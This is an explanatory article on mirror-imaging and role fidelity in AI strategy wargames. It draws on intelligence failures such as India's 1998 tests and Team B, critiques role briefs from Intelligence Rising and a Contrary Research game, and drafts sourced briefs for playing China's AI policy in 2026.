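# Mirror-imaging and role fidelity when players represent foreign governments and rival AI labs

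## What mirror-imaging is and why AI strategy games are open to it

In an AI strategy game, people play governments, firms or AI systems in a scenario where artificial intelligence is advancing. Universities, think tanks, AI companies and training courses run these games to teach and to explore how a race to build very capable AI might go. The roles usually include the American and Chinese governments and a few leading developers from the two countries. Chinese officials and executives of rival labs seldom play their own organizations, so what happens in the game depends partly on how well other people represent them.

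Role fidelity is how closely a player's goals, constraints and way of deciding resemble those of the actor represented. Two opposite errors lower it. Mirror-imaging is assuming that another actor shares your own values, reasoning and sense of risk. Caricature is playing an adversary as uniformly hostile, monolithic or alien. Intelligence agencies encountered both errors long before anyone played games about AI, and in some of their cases the truth later became known.

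### Heuer's account of mirror-imaging

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles from 1978 to 1986 that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts about how people reach judgements on incomplete information. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he described mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side will act assumes that it will do what the United States would do in the same position. The sign of this is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government".

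Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into a foreign leader's thinking may have nothing but mirror-imaging to go on, but he advised putting little confidence in the result. Mirror-imaging is therefore a fault in how someone reaches a judgement, and the judgement may still be right. In Heuer's South African example, American agencies had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, wrongly dismissed it because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against whom it could use a nuclear weapon. They had judged South Africa's needs as an American strategist would. Heuer also warned that analysts who call a foreign government "irrational" have often projected American values onto it, and anyone running a game can listen for players doing the same.

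Heuer argued that even careful analysts who know about mirror-imaging can keep doing it, partly because no one can assess evidence without assumptions. An analyst's beliefs about how a country normally behaves determine which reports look important, and trying to suppress those beliefs only hides them. He thought it better to state the assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

Heuer also compared cognitive biases, the errors that come from mental shortcuts, to optical illusions, which persist after the viewer knows about the trick. He distinguished cognitive biases from cultural bias, which is arguably where mirror-imaging belongs. Jack Davis, who taught a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures, however, counted mirror-imaging among the cognitive biases in an essay reprinted in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He held that no amount of forewarning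 protects even veterans from such biases. His example was the Kremlin specialists who tried to read Nikita Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They had spent years learning how Soviet leaders behaved, and Davis thought their knowledge was usually good enough. Where it ran out, they relied on what seemed sensible to people trained as American rationalists. This is one experienced man's testimony, and Davis conceded that anecdotes cannot replace controlled experiments.

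Heuer doubted that learning more about the other side corrects mirror-imaging as well as people expect. In one experiment he cited, eight experienced horse-racing handicappers chose from 88 items of information the ones they would most want when predicting a race. They then ranked the horses in 40 past races four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 of their chosen items. Their average accuracy stayed the same. Three got worse with more information, two got better and three did not change, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Heuer concluded that extra detail seldom improves a judgement unless it changes the person's picture of which factors matter and how they relate. A player who has read fifty pages on Chinese ministries may therefore become more confident in a picture that was wrong to begin with.

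### The Indian nuclear tests of 1998

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then did not test again for more than two decades. In late 1995 American agencies saw preparations at the Pokharan test site, and many observers credit Washington's protest with stopping the test. In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, came to power at the head of a coalition. The party's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", according to Best (1998) in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a study for the United States Congress. When American officials raised their concerns in April, Indian leaders answered that they were carrying out a full review of security policy and were unlikely to do anything precipitous. American intelligence gave no warning before India began a series of tests on 11 May.

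George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. Jeremiah's report stayed secret, but he described its main conclusions to reporters on 2 June, and CIA (1998) published the transcript. He said that intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed before the tests that the BJP would behave as Americans do.

His account describes two assumptions. Americans expect politicians to drop some campaign promises once they face the difficulties of office, so they read the manifesto as campaign talk. They also assumed that no government would test if doing so meant losing economic benefits. Both would have been reasonable guesses about an American administration. Jeremiah said that the BJP was "dead serious" and that analysts had failed to ask what India's security needs and national pride would drive it to do.

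Mirror-imaging only partly explains the failure. When asked how much was due to American intelligence and how much to Indian secrecy, Jeremiah said "about equal". The Indians had learned from the 1995 episode what American satellites could see, and only a small circle of people knew the plan. Only one American analyst regularly worked on the question. Jeremiah also said that several other governments had missed the tests, which makes it harder to blame a distinctly American way of thinking. Reviewers who know the outcome will also find assumptions to blame more easily than an analyst could have in April, before the tests.

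Knowing India well did not reliably prevent this mistake either. Best cites a respected scholar, Marshall Bouton, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the BJP was unlikely to go openly nuclear. Jeremiah still wanted the agencies to consult outside specialists, including Indians, more systematically, and to bring in people who would argue for a different reading of the same evidence.

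### Team B and the opposite error

After the Indian case, it may seem safest to assume that an adversary is nothing like oneself. The CIA had already tried something close to this. In 1976 its director, George Bush, approved an experiment in which outside experts reviewed the agency's secret data on Soviet forces and wrote their own assessment. The outsiders were called Team B and the agency's analysts Team A. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is named after the outside group.

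Team B, the outside group that studied Soviet objectives, made mirror-imaging one of its main charges against American analysts. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, it accused them of assuming that American and Soviet leaders were equally appalled by the destruction a nuclear war would cause and wanted above all to prevent one. Team B argued that the Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

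The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence* (2009) presented a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. The interviews indicated that the Soviet high command understood what nuclear war would do and wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at all costs. A 1968 study by the Soviet Defence Ministry had found that Moscow could not win even if it struck first. Official ideology held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but no one in the leadership believed it. William Burr, an analyst at the Archive, concluded that Team B's inflated assessment was wrong and that Team A had also misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking.

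The size of the Soviet arsenal had seemed to support Team B, because people naturally infer a plan from a large build-up. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, re-examined that build-up in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), he attributes it mainly to the inertia of the military-industrial complex and the lack of any mechanism to restrain the programmes, though he adds that this does not make them benign. A state can build far more missiles than it needs because no one inside it can stop production, and an outsider who assumes a single decision-maker will mistake the excess for strategy.

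The dispute has not ended. Former Soviet officials may have had reasons to look peaceable in retrospect, and the interviews, as the National Security Archive also reported, include the admission that the Soviets did strive for superiority in numbers of long-range missiles. Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study for the Defense Department, was not entirely persuaded by its findings on the role of the arms industry. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B. It credits the team with showing that, besides mirror-imaging, American analysts read the data without regard for Soviet culture and politics, were affected by political pressures and rivalry between agencies, and looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic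 Capability* found that Team B made some valid criticisms, but that the organisers had set up the exercise so that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

Team B treated similarity itself as a sign of mirror-imaging, and so dismissed one of the few things the two sides had in common. Soviet leaders did dread nuclear war, much as American leaders did. Similarly, an observer who sees the Chinese team in an AI game worry about losing control of its own systems cannot conclude from the resemblance alone that the players are mirror-imaging. They may have reasoned from what Chinese officials have said and done and arrived at a fear that both governments share.

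### Goals, constraints and way of deciding

Role fidelity is easier to judge if an actor's goals, constraints and way of deciding are considered separately, because a player rarely gets all three right or all three wrong. Goals are what the actor wants and how it ranks those wants. Constraints are what limits it, including money, law, domestic rivals and threats from other states. The way of deciding covers who takes part, how fast they move, what they treat as evidence and how they weigh risks.

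Suppose an American had played India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, in a game run in April 1998. The player correctly concludes from the manifesto that the government wants nuclear weapons, and correctly identifies two constraints, the threat of sanctions and a fourteen-party coalition that could fall apart. Then, as a new American president might, the player orders a review, consults widely and puts off anything that could split the coalition. The game ends without a nuclear test. In reality, a small group planned the tests in secret. Jeremiah thought the shaky coalition had hurried the tests along, since the BJP's previous spell in office had lasted thirteen days, while Bouton had read the same coalition as a reason for caution. The player understands the government's goals and constraints but gets the outcome wrong by making decisions the way an American government might.

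Goals are probably the easiest of the three to learn from documents, since governments publish a good deal about what they want. Ways of deciding are harder to learn because they show mainly in conduct, much of which is private.

### How Intelligence Rising runs

Intelligence Rising is one of the better-documented AI strategy games. It grew out of free-form role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described an early structured version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. Eight people played it in pairs: the president and defence minister of China; the president and defence secretary of the United States; and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology firm. Every player received sheets describing their character and organisation, in effect a short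 role brief (written instructions on the actor's goals, powers and limits).

The later version keeps the four teams, two for states and two for companies, usually with two or three people each. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) set out its rules in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* and reported on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A turn goes roughly as follows.

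1. The teams negotiate with one another, in person or over video and private messages.
2. Each team writes down at most two policy actions, in its own words, and divides its research effort among the available AI technologies. It may keep any of this secret.
3. All the teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves everything at once. Teams learn the results of their secret moves in private.
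4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. In the online version the tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lead towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game, which includes artificial general intelligence. The facilitator tracks numbers for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and uses them to judge whether a policy action succeeds. The teams have formal victory conditions, and there are also conditions under which everybody loses.

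Chance also affects the outcome. In the 2020 version, players rolled dice to see whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of scientific talent they had assigned to a project. The most consequential ruling comes at the end, when someone must decide how safe a very advanced AI system is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences between facilitators on this point. Deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves is called adjudication, and it is the job of the control cell, the organisers who run the game. In Intelligence Rising the control cell is often a single person.

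These rules settle part of the role before play begins. The designers' victory conditions define what counts as success for a Chinese government. The adjudicator decides how tightly that government is constrained, for instance whether its attempt to nationalise a company succeeds. The turn format fixes much of how actors make decisions, since every government or firm decides through a short talk between two or three people, who then write down two actions. A well-read player can only partly compensate for that format. Organisers can therefore mirror-image as easily as players can, and their errors recur in every session.

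### Why such games are open to the error

There is a serious argument that games should correct mirror-imaging. Heuer recommended role-playing to analysts. He thought that imagining how a foreign leader will react does little, but that acting the part with others who are also playing roles can break a person's habitual way of thinking. Experiments cited by Avin and colleagues lend him some support. Green, Graefe and Armstrong asked people to forecast decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position, while groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions.

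The finding is encouraging, but those conflicts had already ended, so the researchers could check the forecasts. They could also write down who the parties were and what each wanted. An AI strategy game with a Chinese team has neither advantage, and its players are usually another handicap.

Most of the Intelligence Rising groups met in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, and many of the players came from circles already worried about AI risk. People with a common background share assumptions that none of them thinks to state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American citizens found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Western players should find it even harder to play Chinese leaders, whose background is further from their own.

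When players share a background, the other teams' moves are also less likely to expose a mistaken forecast. In the Indian case, events proved the analysts wrong within two months. In a game, an American team that expects China to think like America may be facing a Chinese team made up of its own colleagues, who also think like Americans. The forecast then comes true, and both teams leave more confident in it. Simultaneous and secret moves add to the problem because each team must act on a guess about the other's intentions, and that guess rests on the same assumptions as the move it is meant to predict.

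The opacity of a foreign leadership creates the gaps in knowledge that Heuer's definition describes. Outsiders see speeches, laws and budgets, but much less of how a few senior people argue and settle a question. The less a player knows about those discussions, the more the player must invent. The choices that matter most in an AI race, such as whether to steal a rival's model or slow down for safety, are also the ones that a government or laboratory has most reason to conceal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that anyone with access only to public information probably has a limited or flawed view of what is going on.

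The lack of precedent also leaves these games open to mirror-imaging. Heuer distinguished judgements that depend mainly on data, such as whether a division is ready for combat, from judgements that depend mainly on the analyst's model of how things work. A forecast of how Beijing would react to an American lead in radically transformative AI is an extreme case of the second kind, because no government has ever faced that situation. Heuer added that analysts learn slowly even in ordinary work, since they rarely find out whether they were right for the right reasons. Historians waited decades for the Soviet interviews, but no archive can show what a Chinese leader did about an AI system that does not yet exist.

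Repeating a game is weak evidence that its players represent a government accurately. The three facilitators who ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising had helped design it and regularly compared notes, and they acknowledge that their impressions are not independent. If the Chinese team behaves similarly from game to game, that may reflect something about China, or it may reflect a stable set of players, rules and referees. This ambiguity matters less for teaching, the game's main purpose, than for using the games as evidence of how China would act in a race, as the facilitators have begun to do.

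## Writing the role brief for a foreign government

A role brief for Beijing gives players information about the Chinese government that most Western players lack. It also commits the organisers to a view of China before play begins. They cannot avoid this, but they can make their view visible by listing the government's goals, constraints and way of deciding as separate entries, each with a source and a confidence level. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) similarly divides a state adversary into objectives, institutional influences, escalation thresholds and constraints.

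### Goals, constraints and decisions, each with a source

The work takes four steps.

1. List what the government wants, in ranked order and in its own words where it has published them. Then ask of each goal whether it would survive if the United States had no AI industry. Raising productivity with AI would survive, and catching up with American laboratories would not. A goal measured against the United States may still be real, but it needs better evidence, because an American author can supply it without noticing.
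2. List what limits the government: chips, money, law, domestic rivals, agreements with other states. Put a date on any limit that expires.
3. Describe who takes part in a decision, which body leads, who can delay it and how long it takes. Organisers tend to skip this step. War on the Rocks, writing about games on a war over Taiwan, observed that most American wargames concentrate on ships and missiles and rarely examine the politics behind military decisions.
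4. Attach a source and a confidence level to every entry.

The last step needs only four labels. "High" means the government's statements match its conduct, or independent sources agree with each other. "Moderate" means officials have said it but risked little by saying so, or a single witness with a stake in the matter reports it. "Low" means outsiders infer it and other competent outsiders disagree. "Assumption" means the organisers filled a gap with their own judgement. Players should put little trust in these entries, as Heuer advised for mirror-imaging.

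Entries labeled high confidence should stay fixed across sessions, and those labeled low confidence should change from one session to the next, so that one guess does not shape a whole series of games. A player can overrule an assumption by giving the control cell a reason.

Most organisers have only public material to work from. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a briefing for players in an academic game, states that the exercise uses only open sources and forbids discussion of real plans. An honest brief based on such material will usually contain more assumptions about how the government makes decisions than about anything else.

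### A brief that makes compute parity the goal

Contrary Research's *People's Republic of China*, the instruction sheet for the Chinese team in a five-team game about the AI race, shows what happens without these steps. The player represents the "CCP Central Leading Group on AI", and the win condition begins with achieving "compute parity with the US (or find asymmetric alternatives)". Compute means the processing power used to train and run AI models. The win condition also includes strategic autonomy, economic growth and global influence.

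The rules page is titled "Contrary Research Retreat" and lists no author. Contrary Research publishes analysis of private technology companies and belongs to Contrary, which the investor directory F4 Fund describes as a venture capital firm in San Francisco. The game was therefore probably an exercise for the firm's own staff and fellows, and it would be unfair to judge it as research. It is still a useful example because intelligent people who follow technology closely wrote down what they thought China wanted, without giving sources or confidence levels.

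The scoring gives the China team reasons to focus on compute parity. Each team has four private metrics from 0 to 100, and the highest composite score at the end wins. China starts with 35 for compute parity, 55 for strategic autonomy, 60 for economic growth and 50 for global influence. If the four count equally, compute parity has the most room for improvement, 65 points against 40 to 50 for the others. It also has a clear target, a score of 70, which means that China has "effectively closed the gap". The rules use a gain of 12 points as their example of how a metric changes in one round. At that rate, a team that did little else would pass 70 in the third of six rounds.

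Compute parity is also a relative measure. The brief defines it as how close China is to matching American AI capability, and says that chip production, algorithmic efficiency and the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) raise it. China's score therefore falls when American AI advances and rises when it slows, even if nothing changes in China. The brief makes this point to the player in its entry on Prometheus, a safety-minded American laboratory whose concerns "could be useful" because a slower American programme narrows the gap.

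Suppose the American team proposes that both countries pause training on their most advanced models. The Chinese player has a good reason to accept if the pause binds the Americans more tightly, and a good reason to cheat. Neither reason involves fear of the technology, because none of China's four metrics measures safety. By contrast, Contrary Research tells OpenBrain, the leading laboratory, not to build something it cannot control, makes safe AI part of what Prometheus must achieve, and includes preventing an arms race and misaligned AI in the win condition of its European team, the *EU & Global Coalition*. The American government's win condition has a clause about unchecked power. Only the Chinese team has no clause about either unchecked power or dangerous AI.

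The rules allow cooperation, and one sample move is a treaty with China on mutual testing of AI systems. But the rules also warn every team that cooperation creates vulnerability, and China would gain at most a few points of global influence from such a treaty. The brief gives the player agents inside American laboratories and labels OpenBrain a "target". In the background story, from the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals model weights early in 2027. If the Chinese team then races and steals, an observer learns how the organisers wrote the role but nothing about Beijing.

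This brief contains both of the errors that lower role fidelity. The goals look like mirror-imaging. The American team must "maintain AI leadership", the Chinese team must close the gap, and both measure success by their position in a contest that the American side defines. The decision-making looks more like caricature. The brief says China can redirect national resources overnight, "no debate needed", and the rules add that its leaders do not answer to voters, so a player who follows these instructions has no ministries to persuade. The brief is better on constraints, mentioning China's dependence on imported chips, its loss of researchers to American laboratories and its need for growth to keep the public content.

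In Contrary Research's *OpenBrain*, the brief for the OpenBrain player describes China as a threat but adds that "China as a bogeyman is also useful", because it is the company's best argument against regulation. That player can suspect that the race story serves American companies, but the Chinese player's instructions make the story true.

Intelligence Rising avoids some of these problems but has one of its own. In the slides for one version of the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, China, the United States, Alphabet, Tencent and every other actor share the same win conditions. An actor must lead the next highest team by three points in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn, or safely develop a transformative technology such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The rules therefore create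 mirror-imaging by giving a Chinese government and an American company the same goals. The slides also include two outcomes in which everyone loses, a collapse of global stability and a transformative technology built without enough safety work. Unlike Contrary's player, a Chinese player therefore has a reason to care about accidents.

A win condition for a government is nearly always an invention, though it makes play easier to score. Governments have several aims, trade them off and seldom agree internally on when they have won. A short list of outcomes the leadership would regard as failure is usually easier to support with sources and leaves the player free to decide how far to compete.

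### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Contrary's brief treats it as a fact that China is racing to build AGI, but specialists disagree about whether it is. American policy has often taken the race for granted. For example, in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a LessWrong forum post that translates a Chinese military article of the same title, reviews the dispute and reports that most experts think Beijing is not pursuing AGI as a strategic goal.

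Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the best-known case for that view in a June 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to reach AGI, and he argued that the story of a race served the interests of Western companies. One of his co-authors on a later paper developed the argument about company interests in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes technology firms promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. A story that is profitable for those who tell it should be checked, but the profit does not show that the story is false, and a brief should not treat it as evidence about what China wants.

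The stronger evidence comes from Chinese policy. The AI+ plan, which the government issued in August 2025, sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The targets are for use of AI by people and industries, and China can meet them with models some way behind the best. In February 2026 the China specialist Kyle Chan reached a similar conclusion to Ó hÉigeartaigh's, noting that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that Xi Jinping did not mention it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

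Part of the dispute is over the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". An official who calls for more of it might want a machine as capable as a human, or versatile software for factories. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation made the most prominent argument on the other side in October 2025, when he wrote that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The LessWrong translator objects that Johnson relied heavily on policy documents that use the ambiguous term, and that most of his evidence fits the general-purpose reading better. A brief that quotes a Chinese document on "AGI" should therefore include the original Chinese term and state which meaning the context supports.

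The more serious difficulty for the sceptics is that outsiders cannot see into China's defence sector. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no visibility into it, and the translated article comes from there. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published the article in January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote it. Both work at the National Defense University, and Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the armed forces' first large computer wargaming system. They spelled out the Chinese term once and then used the English abbreviation AGI, which the translator takes as a sign that they meant artificial general intelligence in the strong sense. They argued that AGI differs from technologies that merely improve existing weapons, and that the military must treat it as a priority and guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it.

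The article shows that a senior military thinker took AGI seriously, but not that there is a programme to build it first. It appeared as a discussion piece on page 7, and the translator found no visible follow-up; later military writing turned to practical matters such as using the Chinese model DeepSeek and buying equipment. Much of the article is about danger. Rong and Hu asked whether people could control a more intelligent system and insisted that AI remain subject to human control. A player representing the Chinese military who had read only this article would be as likely to fear AGI as to pursue it.

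Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has described its founding purpose in similar terms. But Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. An observer who sees China behind and spending on adoption could conclude either that Beijing does not want to reach AGI first, or that it does but does not yet have the compute. The evidence so far fits both readings, but a player would act differently under each once a game gives China more chips.

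People who speak of a race also mean different things by it. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers, which could be true of their competition in weapons and chips even if Beijing had no plan for AGI. Chris McGuire, a former official on the American National Security Council, argued more narrowly in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This may be the strongest case for a race, because it rests on what Beijing thinks is possible and does not depend on anyone finding a secret programme. A critique in Lawfare argues that the metaphor implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. If so, "parity" and "first" are poor goals for a brief, because no government could tell when it had reached them.

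Analysts who dismiss the AI+ plan as cover for a hidden race would be discounting a published plan, as Americans did with the BJP's manifesto. But India also hid its test preparations, so a public plan may not reveal all of a government's intentions. The brief can therefore express high confidence that Beijing wants wide adoption, but only low confidence in any claim about whether it also wants to reach AGI first.

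### What Beijing did in 2026

The brief can also draw on what officials did in 2026, particularly to show how China makes decisions. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, Chinese and American negotiators held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI, during the eighth round of trade talks and under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

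Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. President Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*), and it went on using "artificial intelligence". An organiser who has a Chinese negotiator say "superintelligence" has copied Washington's vocabulary. A few days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

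The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should guard together against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. The two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue opens"), and were again preparing it through the trade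 channel.

The Chinese government's repeated statements about human control are weak evidence that it cares about control, because making them has so far demanded very little of it. A state that was behind and wanted to catch up would also welcome talks, since they might slow the leader and reveal what the leader knows. In Chow's report, former American officials make the same argument for their own side, saying that talks would show Washington how far Beijing has got and where it is vulnerable. A more demanding step would be stronger evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. If Beijing imposed that duty on its laboratories, brief writers could be more confident that the Chinese leadership fears accidents.

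The chip trade suggests that Beijing ranks independence from American suppliers above a quick gain in computing power. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under American export licences. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent said in November there had been "a paucity of orders" for it while China tried to build its own supply. A state that wanted compute parity as soon as possible would presumably buy every chip it was allowed to. Bessent has a stake in the matter, though, and Chinese companies could also rent better chips in data centres abroad, a practice Washington moved to restrict that same month.

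With this material, the entries for Beijing might look like this.

| Part of the brief | Entry | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Spread AI through the economy by 2027 and 2030 | AI+ plan, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* | High |
| Goal | Depend less on American chips | Bessent, in TechRadar | Moderate |
| Goal | Keep AI under human control | Xi in Shenzhen, in Global Times | Moderate |
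| Goal | Reach AGI before the United States | Johnson, whom the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* disputes | Low |
| Constraint | Far less compute than American laboratories | Lin, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* | High that there is a gap, moderate on its size |
| Way of deciding | The trade negotiators also handle AI talks with Washington | Global Times; 聯合新聞網 | High |
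| Way of deciding | How Xi, the ministries and the military settle a disagreement about AI | None | Assumption |

The table has gaps that more reading would fill, and an area expert might change several labels. But readers who disagree with it can point to the specific entry they dispute.

### Two briefs and one event

The low-confidence entry matters most for a game about a race. To address this, organisers can write two briefs that have different goals but are otherwise identical. If play then diverges, the goals are the most likely cause. Both players representing China would read the following.

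> You are the small group of leaders who decide China's AI policy (assumption). Your best laboratories have between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute of their American rivals (moderate). A trade truce with Washington lasts until 10 January 2027 (high). The same officials negotiate on trade and AI, so a dispute over one can stall the other (moderate). Your commerce and foreign ministries respond publicly to American measures (high). Nobody outside your group knows how you settle disagreements. Agree on a method before the first turn and write it down (assumption).

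The truce's end date comes from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The frontier brief continues with these goals.

> Above all, you want a Chinese laboratory to build AGI before an American one does, because you believe whoever is first can dictate terms (low). You will accept slower adoption of AI in industry to give that laboratory chips and electricity (low). You want AI to stay under human control, and you would slow down if you could verify that the Americans had slowed down too (low). You have failed if an American company reaches AGI and you have no answer to it.

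The adoption brief has these instead.

> Above all, you want factories, hospitals and local governments to use AI widely, and you have published targets for 2027 and 2030 (high). You believe that a country gains more from using AI everywhere than from owning the best model for a few months (low). You want enough Chinese-made chips that no foreign government can interrupt your services (moderate). You want AI to stay under human control, partly because a serious accident would turn the public against it (low). You fail if growth stalls or Washington can switch off systems you rely on.

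The adoption brief is better supported than the frontier brief, but its reasons are just as conjectural. The AI+ plan describes what Beijing wants to do with AI but says little about how Beijing ranks that against leading in frontier models, so the player should know that the ranking is the organisers' interpretation.

The organisers can base the first turn on a real event. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The rule aims to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. In the game, as in reality, it arrives three days before Xi and Trump meet. Each team might have two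 actions, at least one of which it must make public, as in the Intelligence Rising slides.

The player with the frontier brief first works out how much training the rule will prevent. Rented foreign chips may have been the only way for a Chinese laboratory to train a model close to the American ones. The public action is to protest and threaten countermeasures while choosing words that let the summit go ahead, since a breakdown could bring tighter controls. The secret action is to concentrate compute by ordering several companies to hand their remaining capacity to the strongest laboratory and buy whatever H200s they can still get under licence. A player who feels desperate may try to steal a model instead. In the AI dialogue, this player will agree to an incident channel, because it requires little of China, and will resist joint testing, which would show the Americans how far behind China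 is.

The player with the adoption brief asks which services already depend on the rented chips. The damage is smaller here, because using a finished model takes less computing power per task than training a leading one, and companies can spread the work over weaker processors. A country that puts AI into every factory still needs a great many chips, though. This player makes the same public protest and uses the secret action to supply hospitals and factories with Chinese-made chips, or to offer to build data centres for the five countries that now need American licences. In the AI dialogue, the player has some reason to want joint testing, since a Chinese hospital that relies on a faulty model is a domestic problem.

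Beijing's actual public response fits either brief. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, and the summit went ahead. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and Xi called for closer communication on the risks of AI. The governments in the two briefs could be distinguished only by how they allocated compute, and outsiders see little of that. In a game, an American team facing the same protest under each brief would have to guess which China it was dealing with, and could leave the two sessions with opposite ideas of what Beijing would trade.

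Contrary's game gives each team a hidden objective, which the organisers reveal at the end and which may explain moves that looked irrational to the other teams. To reflect the uncertainty about China's goals, organisers could draw the frontier or the adoption goals at random, tell only the Chinese team, and ask the other teams before the reveal which set they think it had. The American team would then have to test its assumptions about China during play.

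Both briefs still assume that Beijing has one ranking of goals, which it may not. Chinese companies say they want AGI, the government publishes adoption targets, officers write about surprise attack, and all of them can be sincere. An organiser with enough players can give each of these positions to a different member of the Chinese team and set a rule for who has the final word. If more compute then goes to frontier AI because the laboratories keep asking for it and nobody refuses, the other teams will see what looks like a plan to win the race, much as outsiders saw a strategy in the Soviet missile build-up.

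## Choosing who plays the foreign side

Even a careful brief leaves much to the player. Outsiders do not know how Xi, the ministries and the military would settle a disagreement about AI, so whoever plays China has to work that out from their own experience and reading.

Organisers can give the seat to ordinary participants, area experts (people with specialist knowledge of the country or organisation played), former officials, nationals of the country or the control cell. They can also leave it empty, so that players represent only their own government. A language model could fill it too, though that raises separate problems.

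The choice depends on what the game is for. For Avin and colleagues, a designer's first decision is whether the game should train people, explore possible futures or do both. A training game is meant to teach its players, but an analytical game is meant to use their moves as evidence of what governments would do, so it matters much more in an analytical game whether the Chinese team resembles the Chinese government.

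### The players of Intelligence Rising

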